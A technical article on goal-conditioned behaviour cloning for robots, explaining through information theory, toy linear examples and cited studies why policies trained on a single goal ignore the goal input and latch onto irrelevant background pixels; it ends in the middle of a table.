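# Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning trained on a single goal: why it fails on new goals, and the part played by spurious pixel correlations

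## Behaviour cloning, goals and images

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a machine, most often a robot, to act by copying. A person performs a task many times while a computer records the camera images and how the person moved the robot, and a neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images. This network is the robot's policy, a function from observations to actions. In goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC), the policy has a second input that specifies what the robot should achieve, so one network can in principle put a carrot on a plate or in a sink, depending on the user's request. BC dates from the late 1980s. According to *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, developers increasingly use BC for robot foundation models, which are large policies meant to work across many tasks and several kinds of robot.

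A goal-conditioned policy trained only on demonstrations of a single goal may do well on that goal and fail on all others. This failure can have two separate causes. The policy may not use its goal input, since that input never varied in training. A policy that works from raw images may also base its actions on the background, the camera angle or the colour of the tablecloth, none of which matters to the task.

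### Demonstrations and the loss

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a recorded demonstration, or trajectory, typically contains timed observations, the commands sent to the robot, and some statement of the task. For example, *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) released about 50,000 demonstrations that people gave by steering a low-cost robot arm with a virtual-reality controller. The paper's policies mostly received colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. An action is seven numbers, six for the change in the gripper's position and orientation and one for opening or closing it, and the robot carries out five actions a second. A typical trajectory lasts 50 to 100 steps, or ten to twenty seconds.

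Write o for an observation, a for the expert's action, and π_θ(a | o) for the probability that a policy with adjustable weights θ gives to that action. With N recorded pairs, the behaviour-cloning loss is

L_BC(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Training adjusts θ to make this number small, and it shrinks as the policy puts more probability on what the expert did. The goal-conditioned loss adds one symbol, the goal g:

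L_GCBC(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ, gᵢ)

If the policy puts out a single action instead of a probability for each, the squared distance to the expert's action can take the place of the logarithm. Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, use this version:

L_GCBC(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ, gᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Squared error cannot represent several good actions for one observation. In *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this known weakness as a reason for newer losses. If half the demonstrators pick up a cup by the handle and half by the rim, the average of the two grasps may miss the cup. Diffusion models and similar generative methods keep the alternatives separate. They change how the policy represents actions, but they don't change its inputs.

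These losses measure agreement with recorded actions at recorded observations, not success at the task. A slightly misaligned grasp can therefore lead to images unlike any in the training data, where the policy has had no supervision. This difference between training observations and those the policy meets when it acts is called covariate shift, and it is why *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success on the robot. The losses also don't measure which parts of the image the policy relies on. If the tablecloth predicts the expert's action as well as the plate does, a policy that relies on the tablecloth scores as well as one that relies on the plate.

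### Stating a goal, and feeding it to the network

Goals can be given in several forms, which differ in how much extra information they contain. A label contains the least. It is a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position marks the task. Coordinates say where something should end up. In the simulated pick-and-place task that Ding and colleagues use, the goal is three numbers that give the target position of a block.

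An instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" is easier for an untrained user to give. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey, treats language-conditioned imitation as goal-conditioned imitation with a sentence in place of the state or image. In most of the policies that *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) reviews, language mainly identifies the task, so the sentence often carries little more information than a label would. The wording can also leave it unclear which object is meant. For this reason, *MolmoB0T* (2026), on manipulation policies trained in simulation, describes an optional extra input consisting of the first frame of the episode and the pixel coordinates of a point in it.

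A goal can also be given as an image of the scene as it should look at the end. This needs no annotation, because the last frame of a recording can serve as the goal. But an image of a carrot on a plate also shows the lighting and everything else on the table. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a robot agent that takes its tasks from goal images, identifies this as what makes visual goals hard to learn from.

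Policies also differ in how they combine the goal with the current image. Walke and colleagues stack the two images into one with six colour channels instead of three. A ResNet-34, a standard image network, processes the stack, and three further layers turn the result into an action. The goal-conditioned policy in *UniSkill* (2025) instead passes the goal image and the observation through the same encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. It then joins the goal's features to the rest of the policy's input.

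For instructions, Walke and colleagues use feature-wise linear modulation, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed for answering questions about pictures. From the goal, a small network computes a scale γ and a shift β for each feature map F in the image network, and the layer then puts out

FiLM(F) = γ(g) · F + β(g)

The goal can thus amplify one visual feature and switch off another. Perez and colleagues point out that concatenating the goal with a layer's input is equivalent to applying only the shift, with the scale fixed at one.

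*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) trains a single policy that accepts several forms of goal. A separate encoder for each form maps goals into a shared space, and the policy receives the encoded goal. Most of the training can then use goal images, which need no annotation, and less than 1% of the data needs an instruction. All these designs give the policy access to the goal, but training determines whether its actions depend on the goal.

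### Hindsight relabelling

Another advantage of goal images is that one recording can supply many of them. Hindsight relabelling treats a state the robot reached later in a trajectory as if it had been the goal all along. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace the idea to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993 and its popularity to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. That method recomputes the reward for the substituted goal. GCBC has no reward, and the policy imitates the relabelled data.

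Take one demonstration of "put the carrot on the plate" and cut it down to four frames: the arm at rest, the gripper closed on the carrot, the carrot in the air, the carrot on the plate. Three actions connect them, which may go by the names reach, lift and place. If the goal is always the final frame, this recording yields three training examples with one goal between them. To relabel it, pick any frame, pick any later frame, enter the later one as the goal, and keep the action that the expert took at the earlier one. Going through all the pairs gives six examples:

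| Current image | Action to copy | Goal image |
|---|---|---|
| arm at rest | reach | gripper on carrot |
| arm at rest | reach | carrot in the air |
| arm at rest | reach | carrot on plate |
| gripper on carrot | lift | carrot in the air |
| gripper on carrot | lift | carrot on plate |
| carrot in the air | place | carrot on plate |

A recording of T frames gives T(T−1)/2 examples, so 50 frames give 1,225. Training code usually samples from these instead of listing them all. Walke and colleagues, for example, draw one later frame uniformly at random from the same trajectory for each image.

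*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) justifies relabelling on the ground that the robot's goal has no effect on the physics, so the same actions would have led to the same states whatever the command. Imitation also requires that the expert's actions were good ones for the substituted goal. Ding and colleagues assume that each demonstration takes the shortest route, so every stretch of it is also the shortest route to its own endpoint. Ghosh and colleagues require less. Their policy receives the number of remaining steps as an extra input and only has to be at the goal when the time is up, not get there fast. By that standard, even a failed attempt is a good demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended.

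Relabelling discards some of the information in a failed attempt. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) objects that the method produces only positive examples, so the policy never learns that those actions were wrong for the goal originally commanded. The method also does not carry over directly to language, because a later frame is an image and cannot serve as a written instruction. Lynch and Sermanet worked around this by showing annotators short clips and asking what instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last.

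### What counts as a single goal

After relabelling, "trained on a single goal" could mean that the demonstrator followed one command or that the network received only one goal input. The table above comes from one demonstration of one command, but it contains three different goal images. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits much of the success of relabelling to this greater variety of state–goal pairs. Because the network never receives the demonstrator's intention, a single-goal dataset here means a set of demonstrations in which the goal input has the same value throughout.

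Suppose a laboratory records fifty demonstrations of the carrot task. If the goal is a label or a fixed instruction, the dataset is single-goal. If the goal is the plate's coordinates, the dataset is single-goal only if the plate stayed in one place. If the goal is the final frame of each recording, the dataset is not strictly single-goal, because no two photographs match pixel for pixel. But the frames may differ only in shadows and stray objects, while the intended outcome stays the same. Counting distinct goal values would then overstate how much a policy can learn about goals from the dataset.

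Relabelled frames add real but limited variety. They cover states on the way to the plate but never the sink. In the table, the arm at rest is paired with "reach" whatever the goal. If the goal is the carrot's position instead of an image, relabelling adds even less, because every frame before the lift shows the carrot where it started and so gives the same goal.

### Four tests of generalisation

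A claim that a policy generalises can refer to any of four tests. In terms of the carrot:

- A new start. The carrot lies, or the arm begins, somewhere that no demonstration covered, and the goal is a familiar one.
- A new appearance with the same goal. The tablecloth, the lamp or the camera angle has changed, and what the robot should do has not.
- A new state–goal pair. The state and the goal both occur in training, but never together.
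- An unseen goal. The user asks for the carrot in the sink, and that goal value is absent from the training data.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion for separating a new start from a new appearance. A change is visual if it alters the distribution of initial images, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural. Recolouring the table or adding a distractor object is only visual. Changing the instruction from "put carrot on plate" to "put carrot in sink" is behavioural even if the initial image stays the same. By this criterion, task-relevant factors are the features of a scene that causally determine the expert's action, and all other features are task-irrelevant.

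The test with new state–goal pairs is less obvious, and Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* with a world of five states. Two policies collect the data. The steps from state 2 to state 3 and from state 3 to state 4 both occur, but no single trajectory contains both, so relabelling never produces an example with state 2 as the observation and state 4 as the goal. The GCBC loss has no term that combines steps from different trajectories, and more data from the same two policies would not help, because the missing pair has probability zero under them. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, start from the same problem, that GCBC can do well on the state–goal pairs it trained on and still fail on new combinations.

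This test is impossible with a single-goal dataset, because every training state is already paired with the only goal. Any other goal is unseen, so the claim that a single-goal policy "fails on new goals" refers to the last test on the list, unless relabelling has added goals.

Real experiments often test several changes at once. Walke and colleagues had a second laboratory repeat three of their tasks, and their GCBC policy succeeded in 4 of 30 trials there, against 9 of 30 in their own laboratory. The laboratories differed in camera placement, lighting, robot set-up and the particular objects used. The drop is consistent with a sensitivity to appearance, but there were few trials, and the results do not identify which change caused it.

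### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Suppose that whoever sets up the carrot demonstrations keeps a yellow sponge beside the plate. The plate moves from one recording to the next, and the sponge moves with it. The position of the sponge now predicts where the expert will carry the carrot, though the expert would have gone to the plate with or without a sponge. This is a spurious correlation: a statistical link in the training data between the action and a task-irrelevant factor. A policy may pick up the rule "carry the carrot to just left of the yellow patch". The rule is a shortcut, meaning that it fits the training data and fails once the correlation breaks. If someone moves the sponge to the far end of the counter, the arm may set the carrot down on bare wood. (Researchers use the term causal confusion for an imitator's reliance on inputs that predict the expert's action without causing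 it.)

The sponge misleads the policy about where the plate is, but a policy can also learn a shortcut that replaces the goal. If the drawer-opening demonstrations all come from one kitchen and the carrot demonstrations from another, the policy can tell the tasks apart by the wallpaper and ignore the goal. Walke and colleagues recorded many feasible tasks in each scene so that the policy would have to use the goal image or instruction instead of inferring the task from the scene. Every 50 trajectories, the collectors also swapped the objects, shifted the workspace and moved some of the cameras.

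## Why one goal leaves the goal input undetermined

Using the goal input lowers the GCBC loss only where the goal makes the expert's action easier to predict. If the image alone determines the action, a policy that ignores the goal can score as well as one that uses it. The conditional mutual information between the goal and the action, given the image, measures exactly how much the goal helps, and it is zero in a single-goal dataset.

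### How much the goal can lower the loss

Write H(a|o) for the uncertainty about the expert's action that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the image. This is a conditional entropy, and its unit here is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. H(a|o,g) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the goal. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the goal is worth:

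I(a;g|o) = H(a|o) − H(a|o,g)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the goal tells as much about the action as the action tells about the goal. The same quantity is therefore

I(a;g|o) = H(g|o) − H(g|o,a)

When the goals are discrete, as labels and instructions are, H(g|o,a) cannot be negative. That gives an upper limit:

I(a;g|o) ≤ H(g|o)

If the image already gives the goal away, the goal input has nothing to add.

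With the logarithmic loss and unlimited data, the best goal-conditioned policy reaches an average loss of H(a|o,g), and the best goal-ignoring policy reaches H(a|o). Ignoring the goal therefore raises the average loss by exactly I(a;g|o). Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, prove a more general result for policies that receive a compressed goal z instead of the goal itself. The excess loss of such a policy consists of modelling error, which better training can remove, and I(a;g|o,z), which remains even with infinite data and perfect optimisation. If z is a constant, it carries no information about the goal, and the second term becomes I(a;g|o).

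In a single-goal dataset the goal is constant, so its entropy given the image, H(g|o), is zero. The mutual information between action and goal given the image, I(a;g|o), is therefore also zero, and the best policy that ignores the goal has the same loss as the best goal-conditioned one. More demonstrations of the same goal or a larger network do not change this. The same holds for squared error, where the best prediction is the expert's average action for each image, because with one goal that average is the same whether or not the policy reads the goal.

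*CAST* (2025), a paper on training robots to follow instructions, makes the stronger claim that a model will ignore any instruction it does not need for predicting the action, a phenomenon known as posterior collapse. This does not follow from the goal carrying zero information about the action. A model that uses the goal can have the same training loss as one that ignores it, provided that it predicts the right action at the one training goal, because the loss does not depend on its predictions at any other goal.

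### Many goals, one per scene

Adding goals does not help if each scene shows only one. Suppose the kitchens with different wallpaper now number ten, each with its own task. Without an image, the uncertainty about the task is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The wallpaper identifies the task, so H(g|o) is again zero, and the policy can ignore the goal without increasing its training loss, as it could with a single task.

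Real datasets are rarely this clean, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, give a bound for the cases in between. Let L_goal be the lowest loss that a policy can reach with the goal, and L_image the lowest it can reach without. If H(g|o) is at most ε, then

L_goal ≤ L_image ≤ L_goal + ε

so ignoring the goal costs at most ε. Their goals are written instructions, and they argue that ε is small in most robot datasets. Each recording pairs one instruction with many frames, and recordings with different instructions seldom contain similar frames. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction probably involves opening or closing it. That still leaves up to one bit between opening and closing, but a frame that shows whether the drawer is already open will usually settle the matter.

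The argument depends on the tasks not overlapping, regardless of the number of frames per instruction. If a user could ask for any of ten things at the same table, an image taken before the robot starts leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the request, however many such images there are. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, contains both arrangements. In its LIBERO-Goal suite, one scene supports ten goals, while in LIBERO-Object, each of ten tasks has its own set of distractor objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a robot policy ignored the instruction where the layout predicted the task.

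In a finite dataset, camera noise makes every image unique, so a large enough network could memorise which goal went with which image. H(g|o) computed over the training images alone would therefore be zero, even for the table that ten tasks share. In practice, the important factor is how easily a network can find the features that identify the goal. Wallpaper is easy to find, but a pattern of sensor noise is hard to find and doesn't help with new images.

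Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, restate the bound and argue that training drifts towards the image-only solution when the part of the network that generates actions starts from random weights, as it does in many robot policies. Their reason is that this solution is simpler and barely increases the loss. The bound does not establish this claim, because it shows only that the two solutions have nearly the same loss, not which one gradient descent will reach. Their evidence comes from experiments in which they trained the action part on images alone before adding the instructions. In simulated pick-and-place, this raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%, although the extra stage also meant more training.

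Withholding instructions at first is meant to teach a policy to follow them later, because once the policy has learned all it can from the images, only the instruction can lower the loss further. With a single goal, the instruction cannot lower the loss either, so this remedy does not help.

### One goal on a rail

A small example shows what training can do when the loss does not constrain the goal input. A robot slides along a rail. Its position is s, the goal is a position g, and the expert's action is the remaining distance, a = g − s. In every demonstration the goal is 5 centimetres. The policy is linear, with two weights and a constant:

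a = w_s·s + w_g·g + b

With g equal to 5, the policy's output is w_s·s + (5w_g + b), and the expert's action is 5 − s. The two agree at every position if and only if

w_s = −1 and 5w_g + b = 5

This gives two equations for three unknowns, so infinitely many policies have zero loss. One is the expert's own rule, with w_g = 1 and b = 0. Another ignores the goal, with w_g = 0 and b = 5. A third has w_g = −1 and b = 10, and it sends the robot to 2 when a user asks for 8.

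Suppose the policy is trained by gradient descent with all three numbers starting at zero. The gradient for w_g is multiplied by the goal input, which is always 5, while the gradient for b is multiplied by 1. Each step therefore moves w_g five times as far as b, so w_g = 5b throughout training. Substituting this into 5w_g + b = 5 gives 26b = 5, so b is about 0.19 and w_g about 0.96. Given a goal of 8, the robot goes to 7.88, so it nearly generalises after training on only one goal.

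Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) explain the general rule behind this result in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. When many solutions fit a linear least-squares problem, gradient descent from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without w_s, which is the same for all solutions, that sum is 25 for the goal-ignoring policy, 1 for the expert's rule and 0.96 for the solution that training finds. The goal-ignoring policy has a larger sum only because it needs a large constant, whereas a modest weight on a large goal input has the same effect.

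Small changes to the set-up therefore change the outcome. Every policy in the table below fits the same demonstrations perfectly.

| Set-up | w_g | b | Destination when the user asks for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in centimetres, start at zero | 0.96 | 0.19 | 7.88 |
| The same, trained with Adam | 0.83 | 0.83 | 7.50 |
| Goal in metres, all else in centimetres | 0.25 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Goal in centimetres, start at w_g = 0 and b = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
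| Goal standardised, start at zero | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal standardised, start at w_g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.50 |

When the goal is measured in metres, the goal input is 0.05 instead of 5, so w_g grows more slowly than b, and b makes up nearly all of their combined contribution to the output. The resulting policy almost ignores new goals, whereas the one trained with the goal in centimetres almost follows them.

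Standardising an input, a routine step before training, means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A goal that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, which the table assumes the software replaces with one. The standardised goal is then zero in every example. The gradient for w_g is multiplied by this zero, so w_g keeps its starting value throughout training. If w_g starts at zero, the robot heads for 5 whatever goal the user requests.

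The starting values of w_g and b matter even without standardisation. Because each step moves w_g five times as far as b, the quantity w_g − 5b never changes. If c is its value at the start, training ends with w_g = (25 + c)/26. A policy that starts with b = 5 and w_g = 0 has c = −25, so it ends with w_g = 0 and ignores the goal.

Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This cancels the factor of five, so w_g and b grow together. Wilson and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a classification problem where one input always indicates the correct class, two inputs are constant, and each of the others is tied to a single training example. A classifier trained with gradient descent makes no errors on new data. One trained with AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, gives the constant inputs as much weight as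 the informative one and puts every new example in the same class.

The outcome can be different if the goal is a label made of two numbers, (1, 0) for the demonstrated position and (0, 1) for another position. The weight on the first number and the constant b receive the same gradient, so if both start at zero, both end at 2.5. The weight on the second number receives no gradient and stays at zero. When the user selects the second label, the first weight is multiplied by zero and the second weight is still zero, so only b contributes and the robot goes to 2.5, which is neither the old goal nor the new one.

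### Frozen weights in larger networks

Training can also leave parts of larger models unchanged, as it did with the weight in the rail example. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) states a lemma for the linear case that if the weights start in the span of the training inputs, gradient descent keeps them there. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) covers two-layer ReLU networks whose training data lie in a linear subspace of the input space. In directions perpendicular to that subspace, the first-layer weights keep their random starting values.

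*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) credits such frozen weights with protecting very large networks against overtraining. In *Minnorm training* (2018), however, the leftover starting values harm generalisation, and test error grows with their size. The two findings are compatible because a weight that no training example touches cannot fit noise, but its starting value affects the output once a new input activates it. An unseen goal is such an input, so goal-conditioned policies are exposed to the harm. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually remove the leftover value. On the rail with a standardised goal, that would make the policy ignore the goal completely.

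Walke and colleagues stack the goal image on the current one. If the goal image never changes, it adds the same pattern to the first layer's output every time, and during training that pattern acts like the constant b. A different goal image changes the pattern, and nothing in the training data determines how the later layers will respond. The robot may continue towards the old goal or do something that no demonstration contained.

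In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) give some evidence about which function networks tend to learn when several fit the data. They study functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1, including cases in which one input, x₁, stays at +1 throughout training. If f fits the data, so does f(x) + (1 − x₁)Δ(x) for any function Δ, because 1 − x₁ is always zero during training. They prove for several simple models, and find in experiments with transformers, that training tends towards the fit that multiplies as few inputs together as possible. If the true function is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, this preference yields x₂ + x₃x₄, which does not depend on x₁.

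If changing the goal reverses the right response to something in the scene, the goal enters the expert's rule as this kind of product. By Abbe and colleagues' result, a policy trained on only one setting of such a goal would tend to leave the goal out of its rule. However, their inputs are bits rather than camera images, and they report that the preference weakens with very large learning rates and in some architectures. In the rail example, gradient descent kept nearly all of the goal's weight. The demonstrations don't determine how a single-goal policy behaves on new goals, so its behaviour depends on the encoding of the goal, the starting weights and the training method.

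### Two goals and one junction

When a scene has more than one possible goal, ignoring the goal can raise the training loss, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor for five steps, turns left or right at a junction on the sixth, and drives four more steps to the end of the branch. The ends of the two branches are the possible goals, and they are equally likely. The table applies the identity H(g|o) − H(g|o,a) to each part of the route.

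| Steps | H(g\|o) | H(g\|o,a) | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, in the corridor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 6, at the junction | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 7–10, in a branch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.1 bits |

The policy needs its goal input only at the junction. In the corridor, the goal is unknown, but the action is the same for every goal. The action would depend on the goal in a branch, but the robot's location there already reveals the goal. Over ten steps, the goal input provides an average of 0.1 bits per step, while the bound of Xu and colleagues would allow up to 0.6. Having several possible goals in a scene is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the goal to matter.

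A policy that ignores the goal gives left and right a probability of one half each at the junction and is certain everywhere else, so on average it predicts the correct action 95% of the time. But if it always takes its most probable action, it turns the same way on every run and never reaches one of the two goals. A policy that gives the correct action a probability of 0.93 at each of the ten steps has the same average loss, yet it reaches both goals every time if it always takes its most probable action. The goal affects the average loss even less in longer recordings. With one such decision in 100 steps, about the length of the longer trajectories in BridgeData V2, knowing the goal lowers the loss by 0.01 bits per step.

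Hindsight relabelling supplies extra goals, but these may add no information about how the action depends on the goal. In the six examples from the carrot demonstration, the image of the arm at rest leaves about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about the goal, and the action "reach" removes none of it. The action is equally uninformative for the other images, so I(a;g|o) is zero for the whole set. Fifty recordings would provide somewhat more information, because people vary their movements and a later frame can show which way the arm went.

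Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove that under standard relabelling, the information a goal gives about the action, I(a;g|o), can only fall or stay level as the goal moves further into the future. It falls when different routes lead to the same later state. If a robot makes a mistake and then corrects it, or can place three objects in any of six orders, the final state does not reveal which action came first.

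Zhou and colleagues tested whether this affects trained policies, using simulated manipulation tasks, most of them with several cubes. They trained behaviour-cloning policies on nearer or more distant relabelled goals. At test time, a planner with perfect knowledge of the task gave every policy a series of nearby subgoals, so that none had to reach further than the others. Policies trained on distant goals still did much worse. The researchers also measured how much a small change in the goal or the state changed the action. As the training goals became more distant, the policies responded less to the goal and more to the state, even when tested on nearby goals. Replacing some of the training goals with unrelated states had a similar effect.

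The measure captures only small changes around particular inputs, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is not an estimate of mutual information. They also found that distance alone does not determine performance, since policies can do well when the mix of goals includes some distant ones. They then altered the sensitivity directly by training a policy on distant goals while making it respond to the state as a policy trained on near goals does. This raised success on three-cube tasks from 4% to 30%. The method was reinforcement learning, not behaviour cloning, but the result suggests that weak use of the goal is a cause of the failures and not just a symptom.

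### When one input is enough

Ghugare and colleagues point out that in some goal-conditioned datasets the current state is enough to predict the action, while in others the goal is enough. A policy can fit either kind of dataset using only one input, but it needs both to reach a goal from a state that never appeared with that goal in training. They compare this with a well-known problem in image classification, in which photographs of water birds nearly always have water in the background. The classifier should learn to ignore the background, whereas the goal-conditioned policy must not ignore either input.

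They demonstrate the problem in a world of five states, where the only moves are up and right. The test is to get from state 1 to state 4, a pair that never occurs in training. Two rules fit the training data: "in state 1, go up" and "if the goal is 4, go right". The first rule gives the correct move for the test. The researchers trained ten copies of a decision transformer, a sequence model that here receives a goal, using the same data and loss and varying only the random seed. Three copies learned the state rule and reached state 4, while the other seven learned the goal rule and failed. Chance in the training process therefore decided the outcome, much as the starting weights did on the rail.

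The three successful copies succeeded because they ignored the goal. Ghugare and colleagues confirmed this by changing the goal input and checking that the action stayed the same. They then made the data-collecting policies partly random, so that the right move in state 1 depended on the goal, and all ten copies failed. In a larger world with seven states, ignoring the goal initially gave the right answer, and all ten copies succeeded. When they removed that regularity as well, none did. A policy can therefore succeed on a new state–goal pair without using the goal. Training on a dataset in which the goal matters also does not guarantee that the policy will combine states and goals correctly.

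The same regularities occur in D4RL, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning datasets. In one of its mazes, the agent that recorded the data always moves right along the top corridor, whatever its goal. For their own mazes, Ghugare and colleagues randomised the starts and goals so that the agent moved through that corridor in both directions.

### The same problem in world models

A similar failure affects world models, which predict the next observation from the current one and an action. A robot can use such a model to try out actions in simulation before it moves. If the training data come from an expert who nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the action adds little information beyond the state, just as the goal adds little when the scene predicts it. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *AnyGoal* that a model can fit such data by predicting what usually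 happens next, whatever action it receives.

The researchers tested for this by holding the state fixed, substituting other actions and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert's goal most restricted its behaviour. In one task, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so whenever the expert is far from the block, it moves towards it. A model trained on recordings of this expert performed poorly when the researchers used it to plan a route that avoided the block, although the new task required only familiar movements in familiar places.

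## How irrelevant pixels come to drive the action

When every demonstration has the same goal, the loss does not determine how the action should depend on the goal input. If the policy takes images as input, the loss may also fail to determine how the action should depend on background objects, such as a tablecloth, a lamp or a sponge beside the plate. A camera image contains thousands of pixel values that have nothing to do with the task, and training can make the policy rely on any that help reproduce the recorded actions.

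### Two kinds of factor

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, treat an image as the result of task-relevant factors u and task-irrelevant factors v. In the carrot task, u includes the positions of the carrot, the plate and the gripper, and v includes the background and the viewpoint. For someone who knows u, learning v does not help to predict the action:

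p(a | u, v) = p(a | u)

A policy has learned a shortcut if its own action probabilities break this rule, so that the action changes when only v changes.

Irrelevant factors help with prediction if they are not independent of the relevant ones in the training data:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v)

Because u determines the action, anything that predicts u also predicts the action. Suppose the plate is on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, and the sponge is on the same side as the plate in 95% of all recordings. Someone who sees only the sponge can predict with 95% accuracy which way the expert will carry the carrot. The sponge's position gives about 0.71 bits of information about that direction to someone who doesn't know where the plate is, and none to someone who does. The policy receives both objects in the same image, with no indication of which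 one the expert was looking at.

Such correlations can arise unintentionally. Suppose two laboratories each vary the plate's position and the camera angle independently, but over ranges that do not overlap with the other laboratory's. Within each laboratory, the camera angle carries no information about the plate's position, but in the pooled data it identifies the laboratory and so narrows down where the plate is. Xing and colleagues prove that with two equally large datasets of this kind, u and v share exactly one bit of information.

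Their condition does not cover a background that never changes. A constant background is statistically independent of everything, so it cannot correlate with the plate or the action. Training can still make the action depend on it, and this may be the more common problem in a single-goal dataset recorded in one room.

### A cup beside a bowl

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, use linear regression to show what a perfect correlation does. In their example, a person teaches a robot to pick up a coffee cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands next to the cup. Put the recorded inputs into a matrix M, one row per frame, and the expert's actions into a matrix U. A linear policy with weights W fits the demonstrations if

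U = M W

If no column of M can be computed from the others, exactly one W fits, and it is the expert's own rule W*. If the bowl's position can be computed from the cup's, there are non-zero weights V for which M V = 0. Adding them changes no prediction on the training data:

M (W* + V) = M W* + M V = U

Let M be the matrix of training inputs for a linear policy. When all the demonstrations share one goal, M is rank-deficient, so infinitely many policies fit them. The weights of these policies differ from the correct weights by some V in the null space of M, which means that M V = 0 and the difference has no effect on the training data. Once someone moves an object in the scene, such as a bowl, the new inputs multiplied by V are no longer zero, and the policy's action is wrong by that amount.

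To put numbers on this, measure positions in centimetres along the counter and let the bowl always stand 10 to the left of the cup. With the cup at c and the bowl at d = c − 10, the hand should go to c. A policy that sends it to w_c·c + w_d·d + k fits every demonstration if and only if

w_c + w_d = 1 and k = 10·w_d

The rule is "go to the cup" when w_d = 0 and "go 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl" when w_d = 1. If someone slides the bowl 20 centimetres along the counter without moving the cup, the second rule misses the cup by 20 centimetres. Gradient descent would typically find neither rule. Subtracting each object's average position makes the two inputs identical, so if both weights start at zero, both end at one half, and the hand misses the cup by 10 centimetres.

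More demonstrations with the same arrangement don't help, because each new row of M is orthogonal to the same V. Dai and colleagues report that in their coffee-making task, standard imitation methods sometimes relied on the bowl, so the robot could not make coffee once the bowl was gone.

Only an exact linear relation between inputs creates a null space, so their claim that any non-zero correlation does is too strong. If the bowl moves from its place in even a few recordings, there is again a single best answer, which ignores the bowl, but training can take a long time to reach it. For two inputs with equal variance and correlation r, gradient descent learns what they have in common at a rate proportional to 1 + r and the difference between them at a rate proportional to 1 − r. At r = 0.98, it learns the difference 99 times more slowly, so a policy whose training stops early will still divide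 its weight almost equally between cup and bowl.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real-robot task with a partial correlation of this sort. A robot pulls a book off a shelf with a horizontal or a vertical motion, depending on whether another book lies on top. Both motions are equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurs more often with a different background colour. The researchers tested the policy against a white background, which was more common with horizontal pulling, and traced its failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white. After they rebalanced the data, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

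### A background that never changes

The robot on the rail can show what a constant background does. As before, the expert's action is a = g − s, and the goal is 5 in every demonstration. Now the policy also receives the brightness of one background pixel, which is always 10:

a = w_s·s + w_p·p + w_g·g + b

A policy fits the demonstrations if w_s = −1 and 10w_p + 5w_g + b = 5. In gradient descent, each weight's step is proportional to its input, so the steps for w_p, w_g and b are in the ratio 10 : 5 : 1. If all three start at zero, their final values have the same ratio. Substituting this ratio into the second equation gives 126b = 5, so b is about 0.04, w_g about 0.20 and w_p about 0.40.

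In training, the background pixel now supplies nearly 4 of the 5 centimetres and the goal supplies 1. If a user asks for 2 while the robot is at 0, the robot goes to

0.397 × 10 + 0.198 × 2 + 0.040 ≈ 4.4

Without the background pixel, the same request would have taken it to 2.1. Further pixels of the same brightness make the goal matter even less:

| Background pixels, each at 10 | w_g | Destination when the user asks for 2 | Destination when the user asks for 8 |
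|---|---|---|---|
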